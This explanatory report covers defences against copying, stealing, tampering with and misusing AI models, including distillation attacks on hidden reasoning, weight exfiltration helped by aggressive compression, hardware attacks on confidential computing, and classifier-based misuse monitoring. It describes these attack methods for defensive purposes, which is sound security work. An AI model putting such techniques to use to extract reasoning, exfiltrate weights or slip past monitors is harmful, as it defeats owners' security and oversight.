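A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which adjusts the probabilities to hinder the training of a copy. The owner uses a small stand-in for the copier's model to estimate which tokens would do this. If "therefore" and "so" are about equally likely, and the stand-in would learn less from "so", the model picks "so" more often. The reader notices little, but over thousands of responses the text should become worse training material.

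A related method, DOGe, retrains the teacher's last layer so that its answers stay useful to people but mislead a student model trained on them. Another, Trace Rewriting, edits the teacher's written reasoning before the user sees it.

The October benchmark tested all three defences against copying methods they weren't specifically designed to stop, using a teacher with 72 billion weights, a student with 7 billion and 1,000 queries. Antidistillation sampling weakened the student when the copier generated new questions and follow-ups, but had little effect when the student was trained directly on the answers or trained to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. DOGe's results were also mixed, while Trace Rewriting did modest but more consistent damage. Liu and colleagues suggest that a change that disrupts one kind of training signal may not hurt, and may even help, a copier who uses the answers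 differently. An owner can't choose the copier's training method, so a defence tested against only one method offers little assurance.

Copiers can also defeat some defences by training the student further. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually measure a student immediately after it has learned from the teacher's answers. A real copier would probably continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and gets a reward for correct solutions. Some defences that looked effective at first failed after this step. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it lets through enough information to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. They see more promise in defences that examine batches of queries together, as window detectors do.

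### OpenAI's test of November 2026

The large developers have concentrated on hiding their models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) describes several layers of protection. The model learns from past attacks to refuse requests for its reasoning. One classifier checks what users send, and another checks what the model returns, including the values it passes to outside tools, which could also leak reasoning. The API also ties encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it. In July, copiers had moved encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and had the model write it out in readable form. Now, if anyone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed.

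OpenAI tested these defences with six AI models as attackers. Each attacker saw only what an outside user would see and changed tactics in response to the target's replies. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), gives the average success rates:

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, with its launch defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, with the new defences |
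|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is a large improvement on a demanding kind of test, but even a small success rate can matter at scale. If all 16,000 prompts that copiers sent on two days in July had been such attacks, a 54.0% success rate would have yielded 8,640 pieces of reasoning, and a 0.2% rate would have yielded 32.

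Both the model and the defences changed between the test's two columns, so the test does not show how much each contributed. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's document does not state how often the new defences block legitimate requests. The test also measures only the theft of hidden reasoning, not copying from visible answers and published summaries. Javaheri and colleagues found that simple attacks using this sort of data can improve a student model's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces do.

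OpenAI's own experiment bears on that last point. It trained two copies of one student model on programming and defensive security work, one on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and one on the full text. Both then took two cybersecurity tests, before and after some light reinforcement learning:

| Test, with the largest thinking budget | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
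| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning limits what a copier gains, and the student that saw full reasoning did score higher in every row. With a much smaller thinking budget, however, the student that saw only summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the summary-only student's score from 1.5% to 30.6%, more than twice what the full-reasoning student had scored before such training. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to make copying more expensive, but the copier can make up part of the difference with its own computing.

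Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence from real traffic suggesting that copiers now harvest 90 to 99% less data. The measure is again reasoning, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company on the "number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so copiers who evade its detectors would make the reduction look larger than it is.

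### What honest users lose

许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes the drawbacks of Anthropic's defences against copying. The classifiers mistakenly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Some developers had to rewrite their software because new accounts can no longer edit a conversation's history. Since late September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so honest users pay for requests blocked by mistake. The company says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers, whose traffic amounted to trillions of tokens.

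Mistakenly blocking even 0.1% of requests can affect many partners, because the rate applies to each request, not each account. At that rate, 3,000 of the insurer's honest queries would fail each month, and a partner with average traffic would have about a 78% chance of at least one failure (illustration). For a fraud score, the partner may only have to resend the claim. But banning accounts after a single blocked request would shut out many honest partners.

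Under OpenAI's changes, developers who shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with summaries lose the model's earlier reasoning. The model then has to repeat that work, which takes more time and money and can make the answers worse. OpenAI offers its own compression function, which keeps the later reasoning. Businesses that resell direct access to its models now need approval in advance.

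O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding a model's reasoning because users pay for it and it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. If they can't read it, a faulty process may run for longer before anyone steps in. OpenAI already showed users only summaries, so the new defences remove little that an ordinary user could see. The objection is stronger against the earlier decision to show only summaries, particularly for companies that let a model act without supervision.

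The insurer faces a similar choice over explanations. A partner that refuses a claim may need to know which details raised the score, but a copier would learn a great deal about the weights from those details. The insurer could supply explanations only for refused claims. If each partner refused 2% of its claims, it would receive about 30 explanations a month instead of 1,500 (illustration).

### Marks that a copy inherits

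If prevention fails, the owner may want to prove that a suspect model is a copy. A watermark, a hidden pattern that the owner puts into the model's answers, can help. In the best-known scheme for text, from Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), the owner uses a secret key and the preceding token (a word or part of a word) to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the model slightly favours green tokens. The lists change with every token, so a reader notices nothing odd, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

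If each list holds half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √200 / 2, or 7.1. A count of 130 is 4.2 standard deviations above the average, and a count at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 unmarked texts.

A student model trained on marked text may pick up some of the preference for green tokens. The trace is weaker, so the owner needs more text to find it. If 52% of the student's tokens were green, the owner would need about 10,000 tokens for the excess to reach four standard deviations.

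Such traces often failed to appear in the October benchmark, in which Liu and colleagues tested three methods on student models trained with 1,000 marked answers. GINSEW worked best when the copier generated new questions. ADFP often left no signal. Radioactivity, which checks the student for traces of a watermark, produced a score that sometimes moved in the wrong direction. A student trained on far more answers might have shown a clearer trace.

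Copiers can also try to wash the mark out by rewriting the answers before training on them. The benchmark tried automatic paraphrasing, and translation into French and back. For Radioactivity, the one method where rewriting clearly weakened the trace, the students came out like this:

| Training data | Accuracy | Fidelity to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Marked answers | 58.1% | 0.38 |
| Marked answers, paraphrased | 56.1% | 0.17 |
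| Marked answers, translated and back | 48.6% | 0.09 |

The researchers stress that paraphrasing makes the copy less faithful to the teacher. It also lowers accuracy by two percentage points, which many copiers who only want a capable model would accept. The loss of fidelity matters mainly to someone who wants to imitate the teacher's style or find its mistakes.

The insurer's model returns a single number, so a text watermark won't work, but the insurer could deliberately return some wrong answers. DAWN, a method from Szyller and colleagues (2021), changes the answers to a small fraction of each customer's queries and records which ones. If a suspect model repeats the errors, it was probably trained on the answers that customer received.

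As an illustration, suppose the insurer altered 20 of the 18,000 scores that each partner receives in a year, choosing small claims where an error does little harm. If an unrelated model would match an altered score 10% of the time, the chance that it would match 12 or more of the 20 is about 6 in 100 million. Because each partner has its own 20 errors, that many matches would also identify which partner the copy came from.

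The weakness is that the copy might not learn the errors. A large neural network can memorise 20 such errors among 18,000 examples, but a logistic regression would fit the overall trend instead. Two partners who pooled their scores could also look for similar claims with contradictory verdicts and discard them.

### Fingerprints and dataset inference

A fingerprint requires no change to the answers. The owner looks for inputs on which the model behaves distinctively, such as cases it gets wrong in an unusual way, and checks whether the suspect model does the same. The October benchmark tested a fingerprinting method called DuFFin on copied students and unrelated models, and DuFFin did not consistently rank the copies higher. Its probes worked when the copier generated new questions but failed when students were trained on a fixed pool, probably because those students had not picked up the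 behaviours the probes look for. A copier can also change such behaviours by training the student further on other data.

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2021, checks a suspect model for traces of the owner's training data. A model is usually more confident about examples it was trained on than about new ones, and a copy inherits some of that confidence. The owner compares the suspect model's answers on private training examples with its answers on similar examples that the original was not trained on.

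As a hypothetical example, the insurer might test a suspect model on 50 claims from its training data and 50 others. If the average confidence, measured in log-odds, were 2.4 on the first group and 2.0 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each, the difference would be 2.5 times its standard error. A difference at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

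Szyller and colleagues found, in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, that the method could wrongly identify an independent model as stolen if its training data came from the same distribution as the owner's. They also found that a copier could defeat the test by training the copy to have smoother decision boundaries. False accusations would be a severe problem for the insurer, because its partners handle the same kinds of claims and some of their own claims may be in the insurer's training data. A partner that honestly built a model from its own files might therefore fail the test.

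A dishonest owner can also produce convincing evidence against a model that isn't a copy, as *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024) shows. The accuser looks for inputs that fool many models in the same way and presents them as a secret watermark or fingerprint. The attack worked even on a commercial image-recognition service from Amazon. Registering the evidence in advance prevents an accuser from inventing it after seeing the suspect model, but it doesn't stop this attack, because such inputs also fool models the accuser has never seen. A judge would need to know how the accuser chose the test inputs and how unrelated models respond to them.

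Text watermarks have a related weakness. *DITTO* (2026) forges them through distillation, training a model on an owner's answers so that its new text carries the same watermark. This inheritance is supposed to expose copying, but it would also make someone else's text look like the owner's.

### What a mark is worth in court

The public accusations of 2026 relied on evidence other than watermarks, such as the account metadata that Anthropic used in February. Account records show who asked for a model's answers, which a watermark cannot do because it can at most show that another model learned from them.

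Even if a planted mark proves copying, the owner may not win in court. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had used a simpler kind of mark, fictitious directory entries, and four of them turned up in a rival's directory. The copying was not in doubt, but the US Supreme Court ruled that copyright did not protect a plain alphabetical list of names and numbers.

The lyrics website Genius used a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes to hide a Morse code message in the lyrics it published, then found the same pattern in lyrics that Google displayed. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of use. A court dismissed the case, and an appeals court agreed in 2022 that the claim was in substance a copyright claim, which Genius could not bring as a contract claim.

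The second case is a warning for an owner who relies on a contract. A signed agreement with a known partner is a firmer basis than a website's terms, but the insurer's lawyers may still want it to impose duties beyond a ban on copying, such as keeping the scores confidential. They should also ask for a right to test any scoring model the partner uses. A partner that copies the model for its own use has no reason to sell the copy, and the insurer can't check for 20 planted errors in a model it can't query.

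## How are the model files themselves kept from being stolen or altered?

Defences against copying a model through its query interface don't help if a thief takes the weights file itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but models have leaked. Meta shared its LLaMA language model with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the files online about a week later. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model.

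Criminals have since reached model files at Fireworks AI, a hosting company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, the company discovered that intruders had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. On 24 October, attackers reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Fireworks told a limited set of customers that the early October breach had affected their "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". The company's first notice, on 9 October, had reported no sign of this, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). An incomplete model saved near the end of training can be almost as good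 as the final version, though an earlier one may be worth little.

The hypothetical insurer can still rate a leak of its model weights as unlikely. But if it rents machines from a company like Fireworks, it should count anyone who breaks into that company as a possible thief.

### Where the copies are

Weights spread through an organisation in the course of ordinary work. For the insurer, the copies might look like this (illustration):

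| Place | Likely thief | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | An intruder who gets in through a data-science tool | Delete intermediate versions after each run |
| Storage | Someone with stolen cloud credentials | Encryption, with the keys in a separate system |
| Model registry, the catalogue of approved versions | A developer with more access than the job requires | Access by role; two people approve each download |
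| Serving machines | An intruder who breaks in through the API; staff of the hosting company | Limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| Backups | Anyone who gets into the backup account | Separate keys and a fixed deletion date |
| Staff laptops | A laptop thief, or malware | Allow no copies |
| Customers' devices | The customer | Keep the valuable model on a server |

If each copy of the model files had a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 40 copies and 4% with eight. Real risks aren't independent or equal, but deleting copies takes little effort and works against every kind of thief. RAND's 2026 guide recommends keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices.

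### RAND's catalogue and its five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the most detailed public work on weight theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 routes to the weights in nine groups. Many are familiar, such as exploiting unpatched software, guessing passwords and finding forgotten copies. Others involve people or equipment, including bribery, getting a spy hired, and using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The list also includes copying a model by querying it. The experts judged eight of the routes feasible only for state-level attackers.

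A strong defence against one group of routes does not make up for a weak defence against another. If the insurer encrypts its registry but leaves a copy of the model on an engineer's laptop, a thief can steal the model from the laptop instead.

RAND then defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Every level includes the controls of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
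|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Access control, multifactor login, basic encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people, software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
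| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on an isolated network, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unattainable. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought reducing access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

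### What developers have reported since

Companies have begun to use these levels in their plans. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 recommends RAND levels for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. These levels are targets, and developers rarely publish the level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public security commitments at all.

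Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the security standard it adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which is defined on the company's own scale. The standard includes more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. It is close to SL3 but narrower, because it covers basic insider risk but not sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that the company falls short of even this standard. Part of the dispute is about staff at partner companies who have physical access to the machines, which is also a concern for any smaller owner that rents its servers.

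*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes special hardware to guard model weights, partly for national-security settings where confidential computing is not enough. An insurer has little use for such hardware, but the proposal shows that reaching SL5 was still a research problem two years after RAND defined it.

### Which level suits the insurer

The insurer should aim for SL2, with a few measures from SL3 against insiders (illustration). Its likely outside thieves are fraudsters and ordinary criminals, who would probably give up on a well-kept system for an easier target. But SL2 explicitly leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, and the insurer's register already lists a trusted administrator who could copy the file.

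The two SL3 measures that would help most with that risk are giving fewer people access to the weights and requiring a second person to approve each download. SL3 also includes routine sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices and tests by an elite outside team, which would be hard to justify for a $2 million model. A partner with its own account also has an easier way to copy the model than breaking in, and spending heavily on protecting the file alone would leave that way open.

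A model whose theft could do more harm might justify all of SL3, for example one that had memorised customers' medical records or one that a foreign state wanted.

### Who can open the file

With role-based access, the insurer assigns permissions to each job, and people who change jobs lose the permissions of the old one. A claims analyst can send queries, an engineer can put a new version into service, and neither needs to download the weights. Two-person approval also requires a colleague's consent for any download, so a thief has to find an accomplice or steal a second account. This safeguard fails if colleagues approve each other's requests without reading them. The insurer could test for this by occasionally submitting a false request and seeing whether anyone refuses it.

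Encryption at rest makes a stored model file unreadable without the key. It protects the model if someone steals a disk or gets hold of a backup, provided the key isn't stored alongside it. It does not protect the model while it runs, because an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights into memory, where an intruder with full control of the server can read them.

### How long does a stolen file take to leave?

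An owner can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the rate:

| File (illustration) | Size | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large language model | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| An open language model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned by the insurer | 14 gigabytes | 3.1 hours | 31 hours |
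| The insurer's fraud-scoring model | 200 megabytes | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes |

The delay gives the owner time to notice the theft. If monitoring has a 5% chance of catching the thief each day, a transfer lasting 93 days has less than a 1% chance of finishing undetected. Anthropic has introduced early controls of this kind and wants to lower the limits until theft becomes very difficult, even for someone deep inside its systems. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds that a language model's fairly predictable traffic helps the defender, but the enormous number of calls users expect to make gives a thief more traffic to hide in.

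Compression can remove much of this advantage. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could compress the weights far more than an owner normally would, because a thief can accept the damage and repair it later with further training. They estimate that a thief could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller. At 16 times smaller, the 93-day transfer would take 5.8 days and have a 74% chance of finishing undetected.

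The evidence for such strong compression is mixed. In tests by Brown and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion weights lost little accuracy. One with 7 billion scored only 48.5% on a general knowledge test after compression to about a tenth of its size, while its developer reports around 70% for the original. The larger model had received much less repair training, so a thief who trained it for longer might recover more of its accuracy. An owner who relies on file size for protection should still redo the calculation with a much smaller file.

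The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about limiting output. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to customers. Which view is right depends partly on the model's size. RAND assumed files measured in terabytes, but the insurer's model fits on any memory stick.

The insurer has the advantage that its answers are tiny. If each reply takes one kilobyte, all 2,000 partners together receive about 100 megabytes a day, half the size of the model (illustration). A speed limit would still have to allow for busy hours. A better rule would let the serving machines send data only to the API gateway, and let the gateway pass on only short replies containing a score. The 200-megabyte model file would then have no normal way out, even if it were sent slowly.

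If the file leaks anyway, the owner may want to know which copy it came from. Brown and colleagues found that a hidden mark in the weights was a cheap and effective way to trace a stolen model. The insurer could put a different mark in the copy on each server, but would need access to the thief's file to read the mark.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects weights while the model is running. The processor sets aside an area of memory, encrypts it, and stops the rest of the machine from reading it, including the hosting company's own software. The weights get there in four steps:

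1. The server starts the scoring program inside the protected area.
2. The processor signs a statement of exactly which program is running. This is called attestation.
3. The insurer's key server checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the program is the approved one.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production. Cloud companies have since made it generally available on the graphics processors that run most large models.

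The slowdown is modest. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured a throughput loss of less than 7% for typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 processor, and almost none for the largest models. Chrapek and colleagues reported a 4 to 8% loss on the same processor in 2025, and less than 10% on ordinary processors, where each answer also took up to 20% longer. The insurer averages just over one query a second (illustration), so these slowdowns would hardly affect it.

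The protection has turned out to be weaker against someone who can touch the machine. Researchers published three physical attacks in October 2025:

| Attack | Protection it defeated | Reported equipment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |

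Each attack places a small device between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail also recovered the secret keys behind attestation. An attacker with those keys can forge the statement in step 2 and get the key to the weights from the owner's key server. The researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's protection, because it relies on the main processor's attestation. Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks outside the scope of these products.

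In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, published StackWarp, an attack that needs no physical access. It lets someone who controls the host machine interfere with a protected program on AMD processors. AMD issued patches, but they help only if the hosting company installs them.

Confidential computing therefore helps protect the insurer against intruders who have taken over the host's software, as long as the host keeps its machines up to date. It is much less useful against a dishonest technician in the data centre, so the hosting company still needs guards, locked cabinets and staff checks.

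### Models inside apps

A company that ships a model in a phone app gives every customer a copy. It can encrypt the file, but the app has to decrypt the model to run it, so the key or the decrypted weights must be on the phone at some point. An attacker who owns the phone can take as long as they like to find them.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores. Of the apps that contained machine-learning models, 41% left them unprotected, so anyone could copy the model out of the app package. The study also extracted models from 66% of the protected apps it tested, using fairly simple tools that monitored the apps as they ran. If that rate held for all the protected apps, models could be extracted from about 80% of the apps that contained them. Protection may have improved since 2021, but these models still have to run on devices that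 someone other than the developer controls.

Suppose the insurer wanted an app that claims adjusters could use to check damaged cars where there is no phone signal. The app could include a small model that checks whether the photographs are clear enough, while the fraud model stays on the insurer's server. A thief who copied the app would then get only the photo checker. If the fraud score had to work offline, the insurer should assume that fraudsters will eventually study that version, and should use a different model for the final decision.

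### Has someone changed the file?

An attacker who can write to the weights may prefer to alter them rather than steal them. A fraudster with access to the insurer's registry could replace the model with one that gives low scores to claims from a particular garage, and the average score would barely change.

A cryptographic hash reveals such a change. It is a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, and changing even one weight produces a completely different one. But an attacker can replace both the file and a hash stored next to it, so the owner adds a digital signature by signing the hash with a private key. Each server uses the matching public key to check the signature before loading the model. The attacker can't produce a valid signature without the private key, so the insurer should keep that key away from the registry. The Open Source Security Foundation released version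 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025.

A recent attack on software distribution shows why the check should happen at the last moment. On 29 October 2026, attackers put a malicious copy of a programming extension into the cache from which Cursor, a maker of coding tools, served its users. The chain of break-ins began with an access key stolen from Fireworks, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The malicious copy was available for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers. Attackers could swap a cached model in the same way, even if the original in the registry remained intact. A signature check on the serving machine would catch the swap, unless the attackers also had the signing key.

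Signatures have three important gaps:

- **Clean training data.** If someone poisoned the training data, the insurer will sign the poisoned model and every later check will succeed. Signing a record of the data and code used in training makes it easier to investigate afterwards, but doesn't show that the data were honest.
- **Old versions.** An attacker could put back last year's model, which has a valid signature and weaknesses that fraudsters already know. The server should therefore check the version number too.
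- **Changes in memory.** Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, describe a malicious Python module that rewrites weights in a graphics processor's memory after loading. The file on disk stays the same, and security tools that watch only the main processor miss the change.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for a company that sells a detector for this last kind of attack, and they demonstrated it in their own laboratory. The insurer could partly cover all three gaps more cheaply by sending the live model a fixed set of test claims every hour and comparing the scores with those recorded at launch. A change in the scores would be suspicious unless the insurer had just updated the model. The check would miss a change that affected only claims unlike those in the set, and it can't reveal poisoning already present at launch unless investigators know the right answers.

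### Files that run code

Most owners of custom models start from someone else's file, and opening that file can be dangerous. Many models written in Python are saved in a format called pickle, which can contain instructions as well as numbers. A program that loads the file may run those instructions before anyone queries the model. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a large public repository of model files.

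A safer format, safetensors, stores only the numbers and a description of their layout. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has also blocked most embedded code by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Researchers then found a flaw in earlier versions that let an attacker run code even with the same protection turned on, so an owner needs both a safe format and an up-to-date library. Scanners also help, but ReversingLabs, another security company, reported in February 2025 that two malicious models on Hugging Face had escaped the site's scanner because their files were deliberately broken.

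The store itself can also be broken into, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirmed in July. The insurer should first open each new file on an isolated machine with no credentials or customer data, convert it to safetensors, and sign the converted copy (illustration). Its servers would then load only files the insurer has signed. This keeps hostile code away from the live system, but a backdoor in the weights would survive the conversion because it consists of numbers, like the rest of the model.

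## How is misuse of a working model noticed?

Misuse leaves the model files and their signatures intact, so the owner has to notice it from the way people use the model. The evidence differs from case to case, as these examples for the insurer show (illustration):

| Case | Example | What looks normal | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer uses the model for something the owner forbids | A partner scores job applicants' old claims to decide whom to hire | The key, the network and the payments | The purpose, if the content reveals it |
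| An outsider uses stolen credentials | A thief buys a partner's API key | The key, and perhaps the claims | A change in the key's usual network, hours or volume |
| Someone shapes inputs to get a wrong answer | A fraudster edits a false claim until its score is low | Each claim on its own | The series of versions, or what investigators find later |

The cases can overlap, since the fraudster may also be using a stolen key.

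### What each check can see

1. The interface logs every request, with the time, key, network address, model version, input and output. Logging stops nobody, but most later reviews depend on it.
2. An input check runs before the model answers. The insurer's could reject a repair dated before the accident, or a car that isn't on the policy. No other check can stop a request before the model does any work, but this one can't see what the answer would be.
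3. An output check runs before the user receives the answer, and can catch a harmful reply to a harmless-looking request. The insurer could send every claim over $20,000 from a garage with two confirmed frauds to an investigator, however low the score.
4. A review of the account's history compares requests over days or weeks. Fifty versions of one claim may each pass the input and output checks, and only the history shows that they belong together.
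5. A person judges the cases that the software flags. People can use facts that never pass through the interface, for example by phoning the partner.
6. The owner then restricts, suspends or closes the account. The reaction is further evidence, because an honest partner whose key stops working will complain, while a thief will probably look for another key.

A case from May 2026 shows why a successful block still needs human review. Anthropic's biological safety classifier, a model that recognises forbidden content, blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a virus more transmissible, as well as every related exchange. Staff were also concerned that the work was to take place at a military research institute, so they investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic offers no service.

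Other misuse can't be recognized from a single conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic reports that the studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app and that individual conversations revealed neither the deception nor how the studio made money, so the fraud could be recognized only by looking at the wider operation.

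### What current classifiers cost

Ordinary software can check the dates on a claim, but checking requests written in free text requires a classifier. Early systems used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and the second did not receive the question. Researchers at Anthropic replaced both with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how they then reduced the computation enough to make this practical.

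A classifier that needs less compute first screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. The first classifier's mistakes therefore use some extra compute but don't directly cause a refusal.

A linear probe then replaced the lightweight classifier. A language model produces long lists of internal numbers as it writes, and the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, much as a logistic regression does. For an open model with 27 billion weights, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Training also averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word doesn't cause a harmless answer to be flagged.

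In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a second classifier. The decision on those exchanges combines both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The team ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic in December 2025, and compared it with earlier designs:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real queries flagged for refusal | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
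|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Cheap classifier, then accurate one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe, then accurate classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

The 2025 version of the first design refused 0.38% of queries and added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the 23% still applied, the final system would add about 0.8%. The improvement in refusals is less clear. The final system refused 0.05% of queries, but the team's rebuilt version of the first design already refused only 0.073%, and two of the more expensive designs refused fewer queries than the final one. These refusal rates also include any genuine misuse, so they aren't false alarm rates.

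The gain in security is the least certain result. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the old design's rate, they would have expected to find 3.7, but would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so an owner worried about fraud or harassment would have to train and test classifiers for those.

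Suppose the insurer added a language model to summarise claims, and it handled all 3 million queries a month. A classifier that flagged 0.05% of them would produce 1,500 flags. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 125 hours a month, a little less than a full-time job. At a flag rate of 0.38%, it would take 950 hours. The insurer could use a probe because it holds the weights and can read the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents a model through an API usually can't.

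A flag is more useful if it comes with a reason. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an openly available classifier that names the policy a request seems to breach and gives its confidence. An application can then block a clear case of hacking automatically and send a doubtful request for regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a person. Staff can also count the mistakes under each policy and correct the policy that causes the most.

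No classifier can reliably determine a user's intent from technical content alone. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Its biological classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from obtaining known weapons. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. The insurer already knows its 2,000 partners, so it can apply the same principle cheaply by recording what each partner may use the scores for.

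### How providers found their cases

Leads about misuse come from outsiders as well as from the provider's own software. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Its September report describes nine covert influence operations in which people used Claude to produce deceptive political content. Anthropic credits outsiders with the first lead in two of them. Investigators who track the Russian Wagner group exposed one, and OpenAI passed on a tip about the other after seeing a banned user return to OpenAI's service. Anthropic attributes the other seven to its own detection and investigations.

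Google also gets leads from its subsidiary Mandiant, which helps companies that attackers have broken into. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from that work with activity seen on Google's Gemini models. An investigator who starts from a victim can find misuse that looked harmless to the model's provider.

The published durations are long enough to matter:

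| Activity that Anthropic describes | How long it ran |
|---|---|
| A political hacker working entirely on stolen API keys | A month |
| Criminals using one stolen key to attack other organisations | About three weeks |
| A researcher planning bird-flu experiments from an unsupported region | Several weeks and thousands of messages |
| A reseller serving more than a dozen customers | A matter of days and tens of thousands of messages |

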